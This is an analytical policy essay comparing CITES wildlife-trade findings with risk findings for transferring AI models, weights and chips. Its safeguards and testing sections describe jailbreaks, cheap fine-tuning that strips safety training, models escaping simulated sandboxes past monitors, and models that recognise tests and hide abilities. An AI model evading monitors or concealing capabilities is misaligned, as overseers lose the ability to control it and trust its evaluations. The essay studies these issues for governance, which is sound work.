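This history is good evidence that the founders did not want importing countries to repeat the whole assessment. It doesn't support Conservation Force's claim that scientists in those countries should check only whether the purpose is commercial. Article III already gives that check to the importing country's Management Authority, so the separate scientific advice would add almost nothing if the claim were right. It is also hard to judge whether a purpose is detrimental to a species without knowing something about how the species is doing.

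US scientists have checked much more than whether an import is commercial. According to the official, they usually considered an import detrimental if it encouraged people to take more animals from the wild without a benefit that made up for the loss. For trophies, they looked at the species' population, the hunting rules and whether hunting paid for conservation. They could approve a country's programme for a year at a time, as they did for leopards, instead of studying each trophy.

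The practical argument for a second check is that some exporting countries ignore their own scientists. But it also burdens countries that do the work properly, because they then have to persuade a foreign authority as well. At the Nairobi workshop in 2023, experts disagreed about how to interpret the "purposes" clause, and their working group recommended asking the Parties for guidance.

Exporters also complain about delay. Parties may impose stricter rules than the treaty requires. The EU, for example, makes its own findings for imports of Appendix II species. In Samarkand, Cameroon proposed changing the rules on permits to deal with delays. The United States, the EU and others replied that an export permit does not guarantee that a shipment is legal. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, opposed Cameroon's proposal, while FACE, a hunters' federation, supported part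 of it and opposed the rest in its *CoP20 Voting Guide* (2025).

Higuero shares some of the exporters' concerns. She thinks that in many or most cases international trade does not threaten the survival of listed species, and that findings for clear cases should be straightforward. She also thinks stopping trade should be a last resort, because people who earn money from wildlife have a reason to protect it. Her argument supports quick approval for low-risk trade, which the scoring form already allows, but it gives less support to exporters of rare animals, for which even a small error could matter.

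Cameroon wanted "clear and predictable deadlines" for importing countries that apply stricter rules. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Parties instead voted 71 to 17, with 13 abstentions, for a text without deadlines. The text recommends only that these countries complete their procedures in a "timely and efficient manner".

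## What a risk finding for an AI transfer would have to show

A non-detriment finding addresses whether an export will harm a species' survival. The question is clear, even when the answer is hard to determine. It concerns a single population that people can at least try to count, and even governments that disagree on much else agree that extinction is bad.

AI, by contrast, could cause several kinds of harm. A model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers or make a pathogen, or it could act against the wishes of the people running it. Evidence about one of these dangers is of little use in judging the others. A law would therefore have to name the harms it covers, such as large-scale harm from cyberattacks, from biological or chemical weapons, or from people losing control of an AI system. It would then have to set the test that a risk finding must meet.

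### Three possible tests

The strictest test would allow a transfer only if the model had no dangerous capability. Testers would have to examine only the model, not the buyer. But useful and dangerous abilities overlap. In its explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic puts hacking into systems and writing exploits in a "high-risk dual use" category, but also describes this as daily work for security professionals. A model that could do none of it would probably be a poor programmer. Every leading model would fail the test, so the test would effectively ban their transfer.

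A second test asks about marginal risk:

added risk = (chance of serious harm with the transfer − chance without it) × size of the harm

If a criminal group has a 6% chance of carrying out an attack with the tools it has, and an 8% chance with the model, the transfer adds two percentage points to the risk. Researchers can estimate such differences in an uplift trial, where some participants get the model, others get only ordinary tools, and both groups attempt the same task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

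The marginal test has a serious weakness because its baseline moves. If the law allowed any transfer that added no more than two percentage points, five transfers could take the criminal group from 6% to 16%, and every one would pass. Two companies with equally dangerous models could also each cite the other's model as proof that its own added nothing. Scientists could limit both problems by including in the baseline only what no government can take back, chiefly weights that anyone can already download, and by reporting the total increase since a fixed date. CITES scientists similarly count every animal taken from the wild, not only those in the shipment.

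The third test would allow a transfer if its benefits outweighed its risks. It is the most explicit of the three about benefits, though anyone who decides how much added risk is "significant" must also have some idea of what the benefits are worth. US scientists used a similar test when they asked whether trophy hunting paid for enough conservation to make up for the animals killed. But the people who gain from an AI transfer are often not the people it endangers, and scientists have no special authority to trade one group's safety against another's income.

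The marginal test seems the best one to give to scientists. Legislators or ministers could consider the benefits and decide in advance how much added risk they would accept. Scientists would then estimate how much risk a particular transfer adds and say how sure they are.

### Why a quota does not work for weights

A CITES quota can work because the harm grows with the number of animals taken, and a population that loses a few can grow back. Neither is true of model weights, because anyone who gets one copy can make any number of others. A single transfer to the wrong recipient can therefore do all the harm, and a year without exports would not undo it.

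The number of recipients still matters. Suppose each data centre that holds a copy has a 2% chance of losing it to thieves, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* data centres loses it is

1 − 0.98^n

That comes to 2% for one site, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. A cap on the number of sites would therefore reduce the danger. But the cap would have to limit the total over the model's whole life, whereas an exporter of lizards can ship the same safe number every year.

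Online access is easier to manage because the developer can cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous. Chips are the most like wildlife. A country's second ten thousand chips add to what it could do with the first ten thousand, so a limit on the total makes sense.

### The contents of a finding

A finding would need five kinds of evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what crosses the border. No government has published a form for such findings, so the table is a reasoned sketch. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples.

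| Evidence | Online access | A copy of the weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests of the model with its safeguards on and off | Tests with safeguards off | No model to test, only an estimate of what the recipient could train or run |
| Strength of safeguards | Time that skilled testers need to get past them | Only protections that the recipient cannot remove | Any features in the chip that limit or report its use |
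| What the recipient could already do | The same tests on other available models | The same tests on models it could download | Chips it owns, rents or could buy elsewhere |
| The recipient's security | Identity checks and protection against stolen accounts | Protection against theft by outsiders and staff | Protection against resale and diversion |
| Later changes | New model versions and looser filters | Fine-tuning and added tools | Every model that becomes available while the chips still work |

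A transfer finding could use the layout of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), with further claims about the recipient. The report's chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) divides the argument into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A separate part lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company thinks. A critic can therefore attack a particular claim instead of the general conclusion.

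A risk finding is hard to make for chips because nobody knows at the time of export what they will run. Training time is the easy part to estimate. If 100,000 chips can reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month, 10,000 would need about ten months. But the recipient might never train a model, and might instead run one that somebody else has published. A model with 3 trillion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 1.5 terabytes, so ten chips with 150 gigabytes of memory each could just about hold it. Even a small shipment would therefore matter if somebody published a dangerous model of that size two years after the sale.

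Scientists can say what a given amount of compute makes possible. The rest of a risk finding for a chip transfer would be a forecast about the buyer, which ordinary export licensing already tries to make. The scientific finding adds more for transfers of models than for transfers of chips.

### What capability tests can establish

According to the International AI Safety Report, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), more developers now test their models before release, and the number of companies with published frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025. It is harder to establish how much these tests prove.

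Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that completes an attack in a test is capable of that attack, but when a model fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompt or tools, or given up too early.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, ran into this problem with Claude Mythos 5. Before the June launch, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

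Even when testers get a number, it can be very imprecise. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a law had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have told from this estimate whether the model was above or below it.

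Comparisons between models are more useful, and the marginal test requires them. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a software vulnerability and tests whether it can develop a complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot was promoting the model at a Shanghai conference on July 17 and the assessment came out on July 23, so two governments can produce a usable comparison quickly. This comparison covers only part of the problem, because ExploitBench supplies the vulnerability and a real attacker may have to find one.

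Tests for loss of control are much less mature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

Expert review can clarify what a risk finding depends on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.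 But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A finding that relies on limited ability needs an early expiry date, because the next model may not have the same limits.

Giving METR more access did not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot choose between them, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

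A finding made before any release would also have no evidence from real-world use. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's case for an earlier model and was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer could supply some of this evidence by releasing a model to a small group first.

### How much to trust the safeguards

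For online access, safeguards may matter more than raw ability. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's safety rules) rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

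Expert hours are a good unit for a finding because officials can use them to compare models and to ask whether a likely attacker would put in that much work. Several hours would deter a casual user but hardly a military hacking unit.

A risk finding would also have to show that safeguards are switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports from the company's August disclosure that the filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. This shows that a finding based on laboratory tests of a filter could be wrong about how the company runs its service, though it does not show that anyone misused the model.

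Developers also rely on monitors, often other AI models, to catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. UK AISI checks how well this works in its pre-release testing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and recent models told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. This evidence is mostly about models that misbehave, and less about customers who misuse them, but it weakens any risk finding that accepts a capable model because the developer can monitor it.

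Someone who receives the weights can run the model without the monitoring and filters, and can also undo its safety training. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on only ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. The models in that experiment are old, but UK AISI reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes could still be enough. The experiment also worked on a model whose weights were private, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. Scientists assessing a transfer of weights, or an online service that offers unrestricted fine-tuning, should therefore assume that the recipient or customer can remove the model's safeguards.

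### Anthropic's severity scale

After the June shutdown, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. It hopes developers and governments will use the scale to discuss a bypass in the same terms. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

1. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that speeds up experts scores higher than one that helps only beginners.
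2. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published one gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

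The reviewers add up the scores and convert the total into a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one before. They cannot lower the level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for instance when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 without further scoring.

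Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The scale's most useful feature is that it scores marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

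The scale would still settle only part of a finding. It covers hacking, so a jailbreak for biology would need another scale. It rates jailbreaks, which are irrelevant to a recipient who has the weights and faces no safeguards. It doesn't account for who the recipient is or what the model's legitimate users would lose. Somebody would also have to choose the level at which access should stop.

The first score also depends heavily on which tools the reviewers use for comparison. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass, other models could do the same things, so the capability gain would be zero. Officials who feared what else the bypass might allow would have scored it higher. A government that adopted the scale should have someone other than the developer choose the comparison tools.

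### What a finding on Kimi K3.1 Pro would have concluded

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities as fears of AI-powered attacks grew. It removed cyberattack material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

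K3.1 Pro would fail a test of no dangerous capability. Whether it would pass the marginal test depends on the baseline. It is safer than the version Moonshot could have released, which scored 90.5%, but it scores 48 points higher than the company's previous model. The previous model is the right baseline because attackers never had the 90.5% version.

Later tests support this. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest range. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent setup, with Mythos 5's safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot had released it. K3.1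 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42.

It is hard to tell from the score how much the data removal achieved. The same result can be described as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, or, less impressively, as a fall of about a tenth in the success rate. The benefit depends on which tasks the model can no longer do. If they were the hardest ones, which few human experts could do, the removal may have prevented the worst attacks, but if they were a random selection, attackers could pick other targets.

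The finding would also have to estimate how easily someone could restore the ability. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage that turns a basic model into a finished product, so the rise from 33% came after the underlying model was complete. Anyone with the weights, suitable hacking data and enough chips could try to train the missing skills back in. That would take more than ten examples and 20 cents, because teaching a skill is harder than removing a refusal and the model is huge. Scientists would want testers to try it and report the cost. Neither Moonshot nor UK AISI appears to have published such a test.

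The case for release is reasonable. UK AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and safety research among the benefits of open weights. Refusal might also have caused only a short delay. In July the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, so another developer might soon have published something similar. But a delay of a few months is useful if defenders with early access to the strongest models fix vulnerabilities in that time.

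On this evidence, an October finding on publishing the weights should have been negative, at least until somebody had tested whether the missing skills could return. A finding on online access could have been positive, with conditions such as identity checks and filters for hacking requests, because Moonshot could still cut users off. By December the weights were public and nobody could recall them, so another model with the same hacking ability would have added little risk.

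### What a test result is worth

Even a good test leaves some doubt, and simple arithmetic shows how much. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 10% of the models that come up for a finding are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
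| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4%. Of the 170 flagged models, 80 are dangerous, or about 47%. So a clean result cuts the chance that a model is dangerous to about a quarter of the original 10%, and a flagged model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous.

The right decision then depends on what each mistake costs. Let one unit be the benefit of allowing a transfer, including attacks that defenders prevent with the model's help. Over all 1,000 transfers, the benefits minus the harms come to:

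| Harm from one dangerous transfer | Allow all | Allow only clean results | Refuse all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | +900 | +810 | 0 |
| 20 units | −1,000 | +430 | 0 |
| 100 units | −9,000 | −1,170 | 0 |

The test result should change the decision only if a dangerous transfer does between about 2.1 and 41.5 times as much harm as an ordinary transfer does good. Below that range, officials should allow even flagged models, and above it they should refuse even unflagged ones.

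In the middle row, if testing takes so long that half the benefit is lost, the gain from allowing only transfers with clean results falls from 430 units to 15, barely better than refusing every transfer. If defenders' use of the models doubled the benefit of each transfer, officials should accept a clean result unless the harm exceeded 83 units. This is the valid part of the security professionals' complaint in June, though it has less force when the developer can give trusted defenders access while everyone else waits.

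If just 1% of models in the example were dangerous, only about 7.5% of flagged models would be, which is a reason to use the list to choose which models need testing. With the example's original share of dangerous models, a model that passes two equally good tests has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, provided the tests make their mistakes independently. But a model that can recognise tests and hide its abilities may pass both for the same reason, in which case the second result adds almost nothing.

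The 80% catch rate is the weakest number in the example. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, scientists need models they already know are dangerous. They can build some on purpose, but nobody can be sure that real ones would be equally easy to catch. A written finding should give a range for the catch rate and show whether the decision would change within that range.

### The burden of proof

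The best argument for copying the CITES default, refusal without a positive finding, is that the exporter has most of the evidence. Refusing by default gives a developer a strong reason to hand over its test results and give the testers access. The default also makes sense when a mistaken transfer can't be reversed.

But no developer of a leading model could meet this standard if it were taken literally. Even with its hardest tasks, METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, and nobody can prove that a jailbreak doesn't exist. Scientists would then have to refuse every transfer or, as CITES authorities often do, approve nearly everything with conditions. "Shown safe" would have to mean something achievable, such as showing with a stated degree of confidence that the added risk is below a stated level.

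Gomes argues more broadly that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere, because users turn to informal channels and unmonitored providers. His evidence includes a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the survey is about office rules, which are much easier to break than an export ban on weights that only one company holds. His argument is stronger for countries that cannot train their own models and would lose the open ones they depend on. It supports offering monitored access alongside a refusal, but doesn't show that refusing achieves nothing.

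The opposite default allows a transfer unless officials show that it is dangerous. It protects exporters from slow or timid scientists and spares harmless products a long wait. But it puts the burden of proof on officials, who have the least information, and their proof may arrive too late. UK AISI, for example, published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights came out. A developer that expected bad results would also have a reason to delay cooperating.

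If the invented numbers are a guide, officials should choose the default according to how much of the harm they could still prevent after a mistake. With no test and a 10% chance of danger, they should refuse if the harm would be more than ten times the benefit. If a dangerous set of weights would do 100 units of harm, they should refuse even after a clean result from this test, and ask for better evidence. If the developer instead keeps the weights, offers the same model online, and can cut off dangerous users before they do more than a twentieth of that damage, the harm falls to at most 5 units. Officials should then allow access even before the test, but withdraw it if the test flags the model.

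A sensible law could therefore use both defaults. A copy of the weights could not be transferred without a finding. For online access, the testers would get a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, after which access could begin unless they had found a significant added risk. This second default would be safe only if the developer could detect and stop misuse, so the developer should have to prove that first. For chips, small orders could go ahead without a finding, but refusal could become the default once the recipient's total passed a set amount.

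The same pattern would apply when tests are inconclusive. Weights would stay where they are until the testers had finished. Online access could start with a limited group of identified, closely monitored users. Their use would also provide some of the real-world experience that METR found helpful when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier model.

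## Who would make the finding, and whether other states would accept it

Refusing transfers by default protects nobody if the scientists who make the finding report to an official who wants the sale to go ahead. CITES divides the work between two authorities to prevent this, but it gives the scientists only weak protection from such pressure.

### Two authorities under CITES

Under CITES (1973), permit officials in a country's Management Authority deal with exporters every day and often work for a ministry that wants its forestry, fishing or hunting industry to prosper. Scientists in the Scientific Authority, who only judge the state of a species, have less to lose by refusing to approve an export. But Article IX requires each Party to name both authorities without requiring them to be separate, so a government can comply by giving both titles to one office.

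In 1997, the Parties to CITES recommended in Resolution Conf. 10.3, *Designation and role of the Scientific Authorities*, that every Party make its Scientific Authority independent of its Management Authority and issue no permit without the Scientific Authority's finding or advice. A later CITES resolution, *Designation and role of Management Authorities*, uses firmer wording, under which each Party "separates the functions" of the two.

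Resolution Conf. 10.3 does not define independence. It gives the scientists no fixed terms, no budget of their own and no right to publish. Its main sanction is that other Parties should stop accepting export permits from a country that has gone longer than one interval between conferences without telling the CITES Secretariat who its Scientific Authority is. A government can avoid the sanction by sending in a name, even if the scientist it names works for the head of the permit office.

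In the EU, *Council Regulation (EC) No 338/97* (1996) requires governments to separate the duties of their scientific authorities from those of the authorities that issue permits. Britain's scientific authorities are the Joint Nature Conservation Committee for animals and the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew for plants, and a different agency issues the permits. Kew has a scientific reputation to protect, which probably makes its botanists harder to pressure. But all three bodies get much of their money from the same environment ministry.

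The United States instead combined the two offices. It had first given the scientific role to a body drawn from several agencies, but in 1979 Congress made the Interior Secretary both Management Authority and Scientific Authority, acting through the Fish and Wildlife Service. In 1981 a federal appeals court ruled that the scientists could not approve bobcat exports without reliable population estimates. Congress responded in 1982 by amending the Endangered Species Act so that they no longer needed such estimates. Separating the offices would not have prevented this, because Congress changed the standard of evidence.

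Sharing a ministry also makes it easier for scientists and permit staff to talk, and scientists who do so are more likely to write conditions that an inspector can check, as they did for ginseng. It is a problem in contested cases, because one minister can hear both sides in private and outsiders see only the permit.

### China's two reviews

China already has something that looks like the CITES split. Its procedure for exporting restricted technology dates from 2009, and China Justice Observer's *Measures for the Administration of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2009) lists the rules as still valid. Under the official text, the exporter applies to the commerce department of its province, which has 30 working days to decide together with the provincial science department:

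1. The commerce department sends the papers to the science department within 5 working days.
2. The science department has 15 working days to convene experts, carry out a technical review and report back. It also files the result with the national science ministry.
3. The commerce department does its own trade review. It considers whether the export fits trade and industrial policy, helps the economy and respects China's international commitments.
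4. If the answer is yes, the exporter gets a letter of intent, valid for three years. Only then may it begin substantive negotiations with the buyer.
5. Once the parties have signed a contract, the commerce department checks that it is genuine and decides on the licence itself within another 15 working days.

The arrangements are similar in form, in that a science department brings in experts and a different department issues the licence. Fieldfisher, a law firm, also describes the first stage as a joint review.

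The technical reviewers have a very different job from a Scientific Authority. They consider whether the export would endanger China's national security, whether it fits science policy, and whether it would help sell large equipment and high-technology products. The technical review therefore promotes exports as well as restraining them. None of their criteria covers harm to people in other countries. The rules don't specify what happens if the experts object and the commerce officials want to approve.

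The timing also suits AI poorly. The experts do their review before the exporter has negotiated the details of the deal, and several generations of models would be released during the three years that a letter of intent lasts.

Technologies in the prohibited category never reach this review. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the October draft adds 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies. There is no sign that China intends to turn its technical review into a risk finding, but it could do so without creating a new institution, by rewriting the questions and making a negative answer binding.

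### Candidates for AI

CAISI is the obvious American candidate because it already tests frontier models. Its weakness is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary also oversees the promotion of American exports and their licensing through BIS. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the department to set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. In June 2026 CAISI's scientists reportedly thought highly of safeguards that the Secretary considered inadequate, and the public learned of their opinion only from Anthropic.

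Congress could leave CAISI where it is and protect it by giving its director a fixed term, requiring it to publish every finding, and making the Secretary explain in writing any decision that goes against a finding. Moving the work to another department would be a bigger change. The Energy Department is a plausible choice because its laboratories employ weapons scientists with security clearances and it already reviews export licence applications.

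The UK AI Security Institute is formally better placed, because it belongs to the British science ministry while the business and trade ministry issues export licences. It also publishes results that embarrass developers, as it did with its partial bypass of Fable 5. But the institute depends largely on developers' goodwill for early access, and most of the leading models it tests are foreign. Its findings would therefore mainly be a second opinion on other countries' exports.

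Private evaluators can have more access than either. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Its criteria for independence include holding no equity in the company under evaluation. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. A regulator would want to know how much that partnership is worth before relying on Accenture's evaluation.

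METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the company's models. But METR is small, and it sees only what a company agrees to show it. Its autumn assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or around 27 weeks of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A hundred findings a year on that scale would need about 60 people, all from a very small pool of specialists.

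Any body that holds developers' secrets also becomes a target. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had left exposed by mistake (METR 2026). METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. A body that made risk findings and held full details of how to defeat safeguards would attract much more capable attackers.

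An international panel would be the hardest for one government to capture, but also the slowest. The FAO panel that reviews CITES proposals for fish meets months before a vote. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025, but asked it to summarise research each year. Such a panel could set common test methods and review a sample of findings. It could hardly rule on individual transfers within weeks, and neither the United States nor China would want to give it unreleased models.

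It would probably be most workable for a national body outside the licensing office to make the finding, with a legal right to demand evidence. It could hire private evaluators for tests it cannot do itself, but it should sign the finding, so that somebody accountable to the public is responsible for it.

### Secrets in the finding

A public risk finding could help attackers get past a model's safeguards or reveal to competitors how a company trains its models. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much of the evidence can be left out for these reasons.

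METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and use of AI. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the same method gave only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

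Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions. It had also kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

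The British Parliament got no more information than the public. A House of Commons committee asked about the basis for the redactions, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

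The differences between the public and private versions of a risk report can matter. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. If a law had refused permits at a factor of two, the estimate's closeness to that threshold would have been the most important fact in the document.

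Deeper access seems to come with heavier redaction. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only one internal document. In an earlier pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, apart from exceptions noted in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies held back nothing important to the conclusions. These are only a few cases, but the pattern makes sense because evaluators who see more could also reveal more.

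Cotra objects to building safety standards on judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. She thinks talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Her objection applies strongly to METR's November estimate, which rests on ambiguous evidence that few people can see. Readers have still drawn large conclusions from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

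The objection is weaker for findings on AI transfers, because much of the evidence would be test results. The body making the finding could publish the tests, scores and conditions, and put working attack methods and training details in a closed annex. Similarly, CITES authorities can publish a quota while withholding the location of a rare plant. Once the developer had fixed a weakness, the body could also publish the withheld details about it.

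The law should change one of METR's terms so that the company can ask for a redaction but the finding body decides whether to make it. At least one scientist from outside the department should also read the annex and have the right to publish a dissent that does not reveal the secrets. That would not satisfy everybody, but it would make it harder to publish a sentence like "not yet by a factor of 2" without qualification.

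### Importers' checks

Other governments must decide whether to trust the finding, whoever makes it. Article XIV of CITES lets Parties adopt stricter domestic measures, and the EU uses this right to check exporters' findings more systematically than most Parties do.

The scientific authorities of EU member states make their own findings on imports of most Appendix II species and coordinate them in the Scientific Review Group, which the European Commission chairs. The group considers a particular species from a particular country and can give a positive opinion, a negative one or none. After a negative opinion, member states refuse import permits for that species from that country. The Commission can then impose a formal suspension after consulting the exporting country. Because of this coordination, scientists in a small member state don't have to repeat work done elsewhere, and exporters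 can't seek out the most lenient port.

The CITES Parties have a more lenient rule for hunting trophies from Appendix I species. *Trade in hunting trophies of species listed in Appendix I* recommends that the importing country accept the exporting country's finding unless scientific or management data indicate otherwise. An importing country that doubts the finding is therefore expected to produce evidence. This seems the better starting point for AI, provided the exporting country publishes enough of its finding for others to examine it.

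An AI importer could often check a finding more easily than a wildlife importer can. European scientists need another country's help to count its lizards, but they can run their own tests on a model that is available online or has public weights. A foreign authority could not inspect closed weights or secret training data itself, so for those it would have to rely on the public part of the finding or negotiate access to the annex.

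Wildlife trade and AI transfers differ more in their incentives than in their methods. An exporting country may be tempted to sell too much of its wildlife, and an importer's check corrects for that. A government buying AI chips usually wants the sale to go through, and the people in danger may live in a third country. Import checks would protect the importer's own hospitals and power grid from an unsafe model, but they would do little to stop a government that wanted a dangerous capability for itself.

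For such buyers, acceptance of the finding by other sellers matters most. If the United States refuses a transfer because of a finding and another country supplies an equivalent, the buyer still gets the capability. Export control regimes partly address this problem. Members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, agree to consult any member that has refused a sale before approving an essentially identical one. An AI agreement could copy this rule, and a written finding would give the two governments something specific to discuss.

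### Certifying states

Another approach is to assess the country and leave decisions about individual transfers to its regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for frontier AI and certify jurisdictions that meet them. It would not certify firms or models, and it would not cover military AI.

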